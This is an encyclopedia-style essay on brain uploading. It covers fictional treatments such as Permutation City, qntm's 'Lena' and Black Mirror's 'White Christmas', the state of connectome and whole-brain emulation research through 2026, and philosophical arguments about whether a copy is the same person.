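# Brain uploading in fiction: copying, identity and exploitation of digital minds

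## What brain uploading is, in fiction and in the laboratory

Brain uploading, or mind uploading, is the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. Science fiction has used it for decades. A small branch of neuroscience pursues something close to it, called whole brain emulation. This is a computer model that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet uploaded a person or any other animal.

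In most stories, a machine scans a brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them. A computer stores the record as a file, a snapshot of the brain at one moment. A program then loads the snapshot and calculates, step by step, what the cells would do next. If the method works, the program thinks, remembers and talks as the person did. The word "upload" covers both the act and the mind that results. Each running upload is an instance, and one snapshot can start any number of instances. Some scanners have to take the brain apart to read it, and after such a destructive scan only the upload remains.

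An uploaded mind has the properties of software. An upload that dies in an accident can start again from its last snapshot, missing only what happened since. A thousand instances can do a thousand jobs at once. On a faster computer, an upload experiences more time for each hour that passes outside. At a thousand times normal speed, an eight-hour working day feels like about eleven months. An editor can change a memory or remove a wish, and an owner can delete the snapshot and every instance. Whoever controls the file and the machine has all these powers, and that may be someone other than the upload.

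### The trope and its catalogue

TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalog recurring storytelling devices ("tropes") and the works that use them, has a long page on brain uploading. According to the page, an upload's powers are a problem for writers because a hero who can restore from backup is never in much danger. Writers therefore limit the technology, and the page lists four questions for identifying those limits.

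Fictional uploads work in different ways. The computer may simulate every atom in every neuron, or it may add a person's memories and traits to a default template. A full simulation invites the audience to accept the upload as the person, while a template produces an imitation, and the plot then centers on how it differs from the original. In the manga *Chobits*, a boy programs a robot with everything he can supply about his dead sister, loses the data in an accident, and decides not to restore it. In an episode of the anime *Cowboy Bebop*, a cult's upload machines are fake, and the believers who use them die.

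If the scan doesn't destroy the brain, uploading leaves two versions of the same person. Many writers find a destructive scan convenient because it avoids this, according to the page. When the original survives, the story can be about the rivalry between the two. In the *Star Wars* comic *Doctor Aphra*, a Jedi named Rur tries to transfer his mind into a machine but only copies it. The copy believes it is the real Rur and kills the original as an impostor.

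Another question on the wiki is whether anyone can augment the uploaded mind. If they can, uploads soon outgrow humanity, and the plot moves towards the singularity, a runaway burst of technological change. If the pattern works only when copied exactly, the upload remains a human being in a strange place, with ordinary human boredom and fear, which is the kind of victim that stories about mistreatment need.

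Finally, an upload that nobody can copy is nearly as mortal as a body. Writers who want to prevent copying sometimes invoke the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, which forbids exact duplication of an unknown quantum state, or say that the recording is analog. In *Ghost in the Shell*, a consciousness can be copied but degenerates a little with each further copy. Unlimited copying allows for rival selves, stolen minds and a workforce that costs nothing to enlarge.

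TV Tropes has a separate Analysis page of legal and moral questions, most of which arise from that last possibility. The questions about consent include whether secretly scanning someone is a crime, and what should happen if the original objects to the upload but the upload does not want to be deleted. Relatives or employers might also upload a dead person who refused uploading in life. A person might hold the copyright in their own mind, or the agency that made the scan might hold it, and the owner of the computer may have no duty to keep the program running. Other open questions are whether a stopped upload is dead, asleep or in suspended animation, and whether resisting the owner would count as self-defence.

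Hacking makes all this worse. An intruder can duplicate or edit an upload against its will, and a person could wake up as an illegal copy that a stranger keeps as a toy. According to the page, each copying also gives "you" a 50/50 chance of being the copy, but this claim about identity needs its own argument. An unhappy upload might not be able to switch itself off. Virtual worlds make "synthetic hells" possible as well as synthetic heavens, and according to the page, the hells may be far easier to produce, by accident or on purpose.

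Fans write the wiki, without editors or referees. It shows which situations recur across manga, superhero comics and television, and its questions are a serviceable checklist for reading any one work. Contributors are often uncertain about what happened in the plots they summarize, and the number of fictional examples is no evidence that the technology is possible. The main page reports the critics' objection that uploading requires a knowledge of neurology, even insect neurology, far beyond what exists.

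### From "Ghost" to the software afterlife

Stories about minds changing places are older than computers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Identity Transfer* entry traces brain transplants back to 1899, when a man's brain was put into an elasmosaurus in a story by Wardon Allan Curtis, and then covers decades of stories in which personalities move between bodies. Writers later began moving minds into computers. The encyclopedia's *Upload* entry gives an early example, "Ghost" (1943) by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, in which a suicidal man's despair imprints itself on a supercomputer that then broadcasts the emotion. Only the man's mood survives in that story, but in Frederik Pohl's "The Schematic Man" (1969) the protagonist encodes himself as a program.

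Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981) brought uploading into the first cyberspace stories. In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), the hero becomes pure information on a computer that is too large to fit inside his new robot body and has to operate it from outside. According to the encyclopedia, the device then became a virtual cliché. Pohl's *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984), Greg Bear's *Eon* (1985), Robert J. Sawyer's *The Terminal Experiment* (1995) and Tad Williams's *Otherland* books (from 1996) all imagine a software afterlife that might one day be open to nearly everyone. The encyclopedia also notes doubt about whether copied brain-state information truly represents a person's identity.

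Three works are about uploads that can be copied and owned. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) follows uploads, called Copies, who depend on scarce computing power and experiment on their own nature. The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, a brain snapshot that researchers and companies run as a tool. In "White Christmas" (2014), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, people extract digital copies, called cookies, from living people and treat them as servants and suspects.

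### What laboratories can do

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, which many stories do not. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary would write convincingly like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it was missing. The robot sister in *Chobits* is a simulation by this test.

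Emulation needs recordings of neurons firing in a living brain, a map of how the neurons connect (a connectome), and a model that fits both. All current mapping methods destroy the brain, much like the destructive scans in fiction. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its errors. Recording, which requires a living animal, is much less advanced than mapping. No team has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the level of individual cells. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system.

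The table shows where the research stands for each animal. It draws on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and a later essay by the report's project lead, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | complete, for about ten worms | a worm with a simulated body and a few basic behaviours |
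| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | whole-brain model of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | under a million | whole brain imaged; corrections unfinished in 2025 | mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | brain regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | one run at full neuron count, with guessed wiring |

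The fly maps improved during 2026. In June, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (Scientific Frontline, *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped*, 2026). In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published one for a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). It contains 166,700 neurons, according to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

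A complete map of a brain's wiring is not enough to reproduce the animal. The best-known fly model, which a Berkeley group published in 2024, uses the real wiring of the whole brain. When the researchers stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the feeding circuit in patterns that matched recordings from live flies reasonably well. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, as Schons notes, and the model neither flew nor learned. The human simulation in the table is even weaker evidence. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, and five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show a cell.

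### The fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself, and eats, beside a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* set out to rebut that claim.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the post. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what touches the virtual body, such as sugar or dust, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The Berkeley brain model then computes a response. The program reads a handful of the thousand-odd neurons that carry commands down from the brain and passes their signals to body controllers trained to imitate real flies. The engineers set by hand how strongly each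 neuron they used affects movements such as turning. Visual input reaches the brain model but is "decorative", with little influence on behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Eon warns against reading the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, trained a network to translate between them, and got a fly that walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the experiment and quotes Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research campus, who thinks any random network joined to the body this way might walk. Eon describes hand-set links where Brunton's team trained theirs, but in both set-ups much of the skill of walking sits outside the connectome. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been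 uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, likewise argues that the connectome acts as a switch for routines already in the body model. The wiring explains a narrower part of the behaviour, mainly the route from sensing sugar or dust to the command to eat or groom. Philip Shiu, who led the Berkeley model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

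In September, hobbyists connected the male fly's map to video games and mock trading accounts, and at least one Reddit user worried that they were torturing the fly. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. A connectome also records how many connections join two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells.

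### The distance to a mouse and a person

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years, for somewhere between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions. The savings come mostly from software that corrects its own tracing, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and a method of swelling tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it.

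A working emulation would cost more than a wiring diagram. Schons's optimistic guess is that, if emulating a fly or a fish succeeds first, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The human budget looks low, since simple extrapolation from the mouse in the same essay puts the first human wiring diagram alone at around $100 billion. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work but not to remove the slow steps, which involve handling tissue.

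Some projects are trying a quicker way to model the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the sense above, and it would represent people in general.

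The first true emulations would probably also be generic. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains to emulate one, so Schons expects that the result won't reproduce any particular person's memories or character. An upload who wakes up knowing their own name, as in fiction, would require a further advance beyond the human emulation tentatively projected for the 2040s.

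## Whether a copy is the same person

An upload's being exactly like the person who was scanned is different from its being that person. Philosophers call the first qualitative identity and the second numerical identity, and either can hold without the other. Two copies of a novel from the same print run have the same words but are separate books, while a woman of fifty is the same person she was at five despite having changed greatly. Better scanning would make an upload more like the original, but it would not settle whether the original had survived or had died and left behind a close copy.

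The second question is hardest when a person branches, which means having two or more successors who all remember being that person. Branching would be routine with uploads, but humans have never faced it, so everyday ideas about identity provide no clear answer.

### Four answers

On the bodily view, a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain, and lasts only as long as it does. A destructive scan therefore kills the person, whatever the upload believes afterwards. The philosopher Eric Olson is a well-known defender of the view that people are organisms.

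The main rival view, which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, ties personal identity to memory and character. Olson explains that it supports uploading because the mental life of the person in the computer would resemble yours and come from yours, much as your mental life today comes from yesterday's. If that kind of continuity is all it takes to go on existing, the person in the computer is you. The view runs into a problem when the original also survives, because two people then have the same claim to be you, and one person cannot be two. Defenders often add a rule that neither successor counts if a person branches, but then an upload's identity depends on what happened to a separate brain.

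Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person is the same as whichever later person is closest to them. By this test, a surviving original is the same person and the upload is not, because the original has the same body as well as the same memories. Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley instead reject the rule that one person cannot continue as two, and hold that both the original and the upload continue the person.

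| View | After a destructive scan | If the original survives |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | the person is dead | only the original is the person |
| Psychological continuity, with no branching | the upload is the person | neither is |
| Closest continuer | the upload is the person, if close enough | only the original is the person |
| Branching identity | the upload is the person | both are |

A common argument against uploading starts with a scan that leaves you alive. You lie down, the machine scans you, and you get up from the same table while an upload wakes elsewhere. According to this argument, the upload is plainly somebody else, and killing you at that point would not turn it into you. Wiley (2023) objects in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* that this story assumes its conclusion by reserving the word "you" for the person on the table, since the upload also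 remembers lying down and its train of thought is just as unbroken.

Wiley also denies that remaining the same person requires a continuous stream of consciousness. Neurons stop firing below about 21°C, and doctors have revived patients whose bodies had cooled below 14°C, in one case after about an hour without brain activity. Nobody thinks those patients became different people. These cases are a strong objection to the view that identity depends on unbroken experience, but a weaker one to the bodily view, since each patient had the same brain throughout.

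Branching identity leads to a contradiction. If the woman before the scan is both the woman on the table and the upload, then the woman on the table is the upload. But the two can disagree, and one can die while the other lives. Wiley removes the contradiction by making the identity relation run only from later people to earlier ones. "Who was I?" then has a single answer for each successor, while "Which one will I be?" is a badly formed question. Wiley accepts that this makes "identity" looser than it is in logic. The result is close to the view of Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that what matters is the continuity of memory and character, whether or not it amounts to identity.

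Another way to allow branching is to treat a person as something like a novel, one work with many printed copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* relies on this distinction between a type (the work) and its tokens (the copies). In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects of this kind, and that the leading theories of identity assume they are not. One problem with the comparison is that deleting an instance that wants to live seems to harm someone, while burning one copy of a novel does not harm the novel.

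Many people trust gradual replacement, in which tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time, more than scanning and rebuilding the brain. They feel that the person would survive gradual replacement, whereas the other method would make "just a copy". Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods should be judged the same on whether the person survives. They assume that both produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and connect them through a third method in which the devices replace all the neurons at once. Slowing that switch little by little turns it into gradual replacement, and building the new brain farther and farther from the old one turns it into scan-and-copy. A chain of small steps is weak evidence, though, because small steps can add up to a large difference, as when a man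 goes bald one hair at a time. Even if the argument works, a pessimist can accept it and conclude that both methods kill the person.

### The 50/50 claim

Whether copying gives "you" even odds of being the copy, as TV Tropes has it, depends on when you ask.

None of the four views gives you a 50% chance, before the scan, of becoming the upload. If your body is going to survive, the bodily and closest-continuer views give you no chance of becoming it. On the branching view both successors will be you, so the outcome isn't random, and under a rule against branching neither will be. Even odds would make sense if each person had one indivisible soul that landed at random in one of the two bodies. The wiki claims even odds once, in a passage about souls, alongside the alternative that "you" are always going to be the original.

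Suppose the original and the upload wake after the scan in identical rooms with identical memories, and each knows that the other exists. Each can reasonably assign a probability of one half to being the original. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines a villain in a moon base who learns that someone has created a duplicate of him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or himself. Feeling like the original is no evidence, because the duplicate feels the same way. In "White Christmas", for example, Greta's cookie wakes believing it is Greta.

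The probability of one half reflects the waking person's uncertainty about whether they are the original or the copy, so even someone who firmly holds the bodily view can accept it. Such a person goes to sleep certain of waking as the original, but on waking has to allow that the memory of that certainty may have been copied.

Suppose technicians make nine copies of a sleeping person, one after another, then wake all ten people in matching rooms. They all have the same evidence and only one is the original, so each should be 90% confident of being a copy. If all ten bet that they are copies, nine win. The wiki's rule instead assigns a fresh 50/50 chance at every copying, so the probability of still being the original would be (1/2)^9, or 1 in 512. The correct probability is 1 in 10, because it depends on how many people share the evidence, not on how many copyings produced them.

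Any clue about which person you are changes the odds, and if you saw a virtual control panel, you would know for certain. Elga's principle is also open to dispute, because you can be unsure which of two people you are without assigning exact odds to either possibility.

### Permutation City

Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) opens from the point of view of a copy. In June 2045 Paul Durham wakes in a bedroom in Sydney. His last memory is of lying on a trolley before a brain scan, and he briefly hopes he has just forgotten coming home. When he speaks a password, a control panel appears in midair, and he knows that he is the Copy. While preparing for the scan he had taken secret comfort in the thought that he would "remain" outside, but that has come true only for the flesh-and-blood Durham.

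This is Durham's fifth Copy. The other four shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes of waking. The fifth tries to do the same and finds a note from the original Durham, who has had the exit disabled. International software standards require the exit for purely technical reasons, and the law does not count a Copy as human. The Copy can't believe that he would do this to anyone, then understands how he was able to. Durham had nothing to fear from the Copy's future once it was no longer his own, and he could pass the sabotage off as self-control.

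Almost all Copies in the novel are made from people who were very old or dying, and about 15% of those Copies choose to end their existence soon after waking. All Copies of young, healthy people do the same. Durham's Copy resents the original Durham, who still lives in his apartment, spends his money and sleeps with his partner, while a dying person's Copy has no such rival.

Computing power is limited in the novel, so every Copy runs at least seventeen times slower than life. A relative who slows down to spend an afternoon with one loses half a week, and most families send video recordings instead. Copies have to pay for their own processing. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes how those with less money fall into "slow clubs", where they run even slower and experience less time for each year that passes outside.

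Other characters test the theories of identity in different ways. Thomas Riemann is dead, but his Copy cannot think of itself as his innocent software child and punishes itself endlessly for his crime. A Copy named Peer edits away so much of his past as David Hawthorne that he comes to see himself as a series of people joined by a thread of memory. Peer's case is a problem for the psychological view even without branching, because its defenders have to say how much editing a person can survive, and there is no obvious place to draw the line.

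### The ten-second experiment and the dust theory

Durham wants a Copy of himself as a test subject. In the central experiment, the computer starts from the Copy's present state and first calculates his state ten seconds later, including his memories of those ten seconds. It then works backwards through the states in between. The Copy notices nothing odd and experiences the seconds in their usual order, because his state at second seven contains memories of second six and none of second eight, whichever the computer produced first.

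From this Durham builds what the novel calls the dust theory, which has three premises and a startling conclusion:

1. The right sequence of mental states is enough for experience. A Copy has a mind because its states follow the pattern of a mind, whatever it runs on.
2. The arrangement of those states in time and space makes no difference to the experience. They could occur out of order or on different continents.
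3. Causation is nothing more than correlation between states, so one state does not have to produce the next.
4. Therefore no computer is necessary. If matching states occur anywhere, scattered through the universe like dust, the experience occurs too.

A Copy would then continue to exist after its computer is switched off, because its next moment exists somewhere in the dust. Durham believes this has already happened to him more than once. He remembers being a Copy, being shut down, and waking each time into a life in which the memory could be explained away.

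Durham decides to prove it by launching a universe in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. According to Danny Reviews' *Permutation City*, he plans to run it for only a few minutes, starting from a "Garden of Eden" configuration, a state that the rules could never have produced from an earlier one. The dust is supposed to supply the rest of the run. In Egan's synopsis of *Permutation City* (2007), Durham hires Maria Deluca, an unemployed programmer, to design the seed of a living world inside the Autoverse, a simpler simulated chemistry. Egan later regretted the book's easy treatment of evolving intelligent life this way.

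In the novel the plan works. Durham kills himself, expecting to continue in the simulated universe, and Copies of him, Maria and others wake in a virtual city there, in a universe that never stops growing. Over thousands of subjective years, intelligent swarms of insect-like creatures evolve in the Autoverse. They find a way to explain their world without creators, their physics begins to override the city's, and the city collapses.

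Durham thought that if he could trace his history back to a Garden of Eden, a state with no predecessor, no rival explanation of his life could exist. Egan acknowledges in *The Dust Theory*, an FAQ about the novel, that the mathematician Yair Glasner found a flaw in this reasoning. By a theorem of Moore and Myhill, an automaton has Garden of Eden states only if some of its other states could have arisen in more than one way. So in general, Durham could not trace his history back with certainty.

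Egan also concedes two objections to the experiments. First, a computer almost certainly cannot compute the Copy's state at ten seconds without first computing the states in between. A feasible version would calculate those states in an obscure encoding that no observer could recognise, then write out the final state in the ordinary form, but Egan thought that too complicated for readers. Second, the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines what he will report, whatever order the computer uses. Durham's Copy realises this in the book, but Egan finds it believable that a man obsessed with the idea would try anyway, in case something surprised him.

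Both concessions are compatible with the theory, because it rests on the premises rather than the experiment. A more serious objection is that a series of states might produce experience only if each state causes the next. Egan replies that, on the dust theory, causation is only correlation, so there is no further link that could be missing. This restates the third premise without supporting it. Anyone who thinks causation is more than correlation can reject the theory on this point and still accept that Copies are conscious, since in an ordinary computer each state does cause the next.

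Random events in the dust make up Durham's next thought only under a rule that assigns each event to a part of that thought. If any rule is allowed, almost any collection of events could stand for almost any mind. The rule then contains the pattern, and the dust contributes very little.

Egan himself doubts the theory because the universe is too orderly. He argues that if every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, those in which chaos surrounds the observers would outnumber those with uniform physical laws by billions to one. By reasoning similar to that in the case of the ten sleepers, a typical observer should then expect to see chaos, but we see regular laws. Egan wrote the city's collapse to dramatise this dissatisfaction. He takes the theory "not very seriously", but says that no purely logical refutation has yet convinced him.

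### What people believe

People who preserve brains in the hope of later revival have a practical stake in the question. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work or have worked in the field to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did. One question asked whether they would expect whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, to revive them, with their experience continuing. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned towards no, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not, and one was unsure.

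The sample is small and came largely from the researchers' own contacts and the speakers at one conference. People join such a field partly because they expect revival to work. An earlier survey of cryonicists, which McKenzie and colleagues cite, found that only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

Academic philosophers are more doubtful. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey that asked them about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter elsewhere. About 40% called that death and 35% survival. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Uploading* (2014) that the arguments about uploading parallel those about teletransportation, but the survey's respondents were more likely to call uploading death. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% called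 it death and 27.5% survival. Doubt that a computer can be conscious may explain some of the difference, since a teletransporter produces a living body.

Asking an upload would not settle the dispute because, as one of the practitioners pointed out, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was. Supporters of emulation also disagree about whether a branch may be deleted. Cerullo and Wiley hold that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating it would be a death. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth ties identity mainly to memories, so deleting a branch could be acceptable in some circumstances if its memories survive elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues observe that someone who expects the emulation to be them has more reason to worry about who controls the computer.

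## How uploads are put to work and punished in the stories

Whoever runs an upload's computer can copy the upload, set its speed, choose the state it wakes in, decide what it hears about the outside world, and refuse to let it stop.

Frederik Pohl used several of these powers in "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), before computers seemed a natural place to put a mind. After an explosion kills everyone in a town, an advertising man named Dorchin records the dead people's minds and puts them into tiny robots in a tabletop model of the town. His staff try out a campaign on them each day and erase their memories each night, so each campaign reaches people who have never heard of it. For Guy Burckhardt, one of the residents, every day is 15 June and full of strange, aggressive advertising. He works out what is happening, but the next reset will make him forget it.

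### The state an upload wakes in

The companies in qntm's "Lena" (2021) also depend on resets. The story is written in the flat, helpful tone of an encyclopedia, and readers have to work out from its jargon what people have been doing. In August 2031, researchers at the University of New Mexico scan the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, with his consent. Earlier scans crashed soon after starting. His scan, a file called MMAcevedo, is the first to run properly, and it makes him briefly famous.

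Acevedo went into the scanner in a good mood, without knowing what people would later do to uploads, so every instance wakes excited, friendly and curious about which experiment it has joined. Nearly all later uploads come from people who do know, and they wake disoriented and then terrified. They won't work until operators put them through standard procedures called "red-washing" and "blue-washing". qntm never explains these terms. A reader on the forum feddit.it takes red-washing to be torture, which fits a later remark in the story that MMAcevedo responds poorly, but does respond, to "red motivation".

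MMAcevedo doesn't need the procedures for securing an upload's cooperation. Almost no computing time goes on this, and its duty cycle on suitable work is 99.4%. Its good nature, preserved at the moment of the scan, makes it especially useful to the people exploiting it.

### What the upload is told

Operators in "Lena" have found by trial and error that the upload MMAcevedo works best when told it is the second quarter of 2033. It concludes that brain emulation is in its exciting early years and starts work. If they say 2031 or 2032, it becomes suspicious because its surroundings are too well made for that date. A date in the 2040s leads to awkward questions about politics, and one after 2100 causes disbelief or alarm.

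The upload also wants to meet the original Acevedo. Operators usually make the excuse that he is overworked because the research is going so well. When a job requires telling the upload the true year, they give it a shortened and mostly invented history in which Acevedo is enjoying his retirement. He actually died in 2073, but instances that learn this become withdrawn and reluctant to work.

Police use the same kind of deception in "White Christmas", a *Black Mirror* episode by Charlie Brooker. On Christmas Day, Matt and Joe are in a snowbound cabin that they have apparently shared for five years, hardly talking. Matt cooks lunch and tells stories about his past until Joe tells his own. After a quarrel, Joe's girlfriend, Beth, had "blocked" him using an implant that made each appear to the other as a grey blur. The block also covered her daughter, whom Joe believed was his and could see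 only as a silhouette. For years he left Christmas presents for the girl at the cabin of Beth's father. When Beth died, the block lifted. Joe went to meet the girl and saw at once that another man was her father. He killed her grandfather with a snow globe and ran. The girl went out into the snow and froze to death.

After Joe confesses, Matt disappears. The Joe in the cabin is a cookie that the police made from the real Joe, who is in a cell. Matt, who faces charges of his own, obtained the confession in exchange for his freedom. Earlier, when Matt described his old job training cookies, Joe was appalled on their behalf, not knowing he was one.

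The cookie's confession is evidence against Joe only if the cookie remembers and feels guilt much as Joe does. That similarity makes it hard to justify treating the cookie as an object, yet the officers do so as soon as they have the confession.

### The clock

By the end of Acevedo's life, operators in "Lena" can run uploads in banks of millions at a hundred times normal speed. On menial jobs, such as driving vehicles or operating warehouse drones, MMAcevedo's work gets worse after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and it openly revolts within another 100. At a hundred times normal speed, 300 subjective hours take three hours of real time. An operator could therefore delete each instance after three hours, before it revolts, and start a fresh one, repeating this eight times a day. Images made specially for such work stay docile for thousands of hours.

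In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", Matt uses simulated solitude to force a copied mind to work. Greta, a wealthy woman, pays a company called Smartelligence to copy her mind into a "cookie" that will run her house, since nobody knows her tastes better. Matt's job is to train the copy. He explains to her what she is, and when she screams he mutes her. He gives her a simulated body and a control desk in a blank white room. When she refuses to work, he changes the time setting so that she spends weeks alone with nothing to do and no ability to sleep. She refuses again and gets six months, though Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) puts Matt's wait at about a minute. After that she is desperate for any task, and the last scenes show her opening the blinds, warming the floor and making toast slightly underdone.

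Matt can put a cookie through six months of solitary confinement in a minute, by moving a finger. Doing the same to a human prisoner would be expensive, because it would require a cell, food and guards. Matt also doesn't have to watch the cookie suffer, because all he can see is a white plastic egg with a blue light. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes*, part of a close study of the episode's technology, the company's neutral labels, such as "time adjustment", and its looping cartoon animations help to hide what the control does. Trainers sometimes go too far and the cookie breaks down. Matt says the company sells the broken cookies to the games industry as cannon fodder for a war game.

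Joe's cookie has already confessed when an officer sets his clock to 1,000 years a minute and leaves for Christmas. At that setting, one day lasts 1.44 million years for him. Wizzard's "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Everyday" plays on a radio he cannot silence. A commenter on the Reactor review assumed the officers would be away from Christmas Eve to Boxing Day, more than 3,300 minutes, and calculated that he would spend over three million years there and hear the song some 350 billion times.

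Joe's cookie is set to run at about 526 million times normal speed, whereas the Fudan simulation ran about 120 times slower than real time. The cookie might also not survive long enough to suffer the full punishment. In "Lena", an instance develops dementia at 59 even with ideal care, and the longest-lived one in any experiment reaches brain death at a subjective age of 145. If Joe's cookie aged like that, it would be dead in less than nine seconds. The punishment works only if the device also keeps the mind from deteriorating, and someone would have had to design that further cruelty.

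### Copies and their owner

Acevedo controls his brain image from 2031 to 2049, and in that time laboratories make more than 80 duplicates, each with permission from him or from an organisation he set up to manage the rights. Then it emerges that people are sharing the file widely without permission. He goes to court, and a series of American rulings finds he has no right to control how anyone uses the image. Rival images may be better workers, but his is now free and becomes the most widely copied.

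Between 6.5 and 10 million instances are running at any moment. Ten million instances running at 100 times normal speed would together live through a billion subjective years each calendar year. The article's estimate for all legal copies so far is 152 billion subjective years, and counting unlicensed, modified copies raises that figure about tenfold.

The title comes from a real picture whose subject also lost control of it. In the 1970s, engineers scanned part of a photograph of the model Lena Forsén from the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*, and it became a standard test image for image-processing software. One participant in the MetaFilter discussion *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) points out that researchers used it at first without her consent and later against her wishes. In 2019 Forsén said that she had retired from modelling long ago and that it was time she retired from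 tech too. Another participant was reminded of Henrietta Lacks. Doctors in Baltimore took cells from her tumour in 1951 without asking her, and laboratories have been growing and selling their descendants ever since.

The fictional rulings are plausible. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California decided that John Moore did not own the cells from his removed spleen, which his doctor had developed into a valuable cell line, though he could sue the doctor for hiding a financial interest in them. Unlike a spleen, a brain snapshot is also a record of everything the person remembers, so privacy law might give a real Acevedo more control than Moore had. European data protection law, for example, lets living people demand the erasure of records about them in some circumstances, but it does not generally cover the dead.

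All of these rules concern the person who was scanned. Present law does not recognise any program as a person, so the instance doing the work could not sue for wages or for its freedom. In the Amazon comedy series *Upload* (2020–2025), Nathan dies young and lives on in a luxurious virtual resort because his girlfriend pays the company that runs it, and she can control his account. Residents on the cheapest plan get two gigabytes of data a month and freeze when it runs out. Under existing contract law, the girlfriend would most likely be the customer, and Nathan would be part of what she had bought.

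### Permission to stop

In "Lena", only the first run of MMAcevedo ends at the upload's request. The researchers start it on 10 August 2031 at 8.3% of human speed. It reports extreme discomfort, which they later trace to a fault in its simulated sense of touch, and asks them to shut it down. They do so after it has run for 7 minutes and 15 seconds of its own time, or nearly an hour and a half of theirs. They then build it a more comfortable environment, and before the end of the month it attends a press conference with the original Acevedo.

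By the time the encyclopedia article appears, operators treat reluctance as a performance measure and check how many hours an image will work before it revolts when choosing one for a job. Near the end of his life, Acevedo calls being uploaded the greatest mistake he ever made and wants every copy deleted. Several countries ban the use of MMAcevedo, but nobody can withdraw the file from circulation.

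In later episodes of *Black Mirror*, cookies gain some legal protection. "Black Museum" (2017) is set in a roadside museum of criminal technology owned by Rolo Haynes. One exhibit is a toy monkey containing the mind of a woman named Carrie, who can communicate only by triggering one of two recorded phrases. Haynes tells a visitor that the United Nations has since banned such transfers and that a container must now allow a mind to express at least five emotions. The entertainment site Heavy concludes that by this point in the series' timeline, cookies have rights and violating those rights is a crime.

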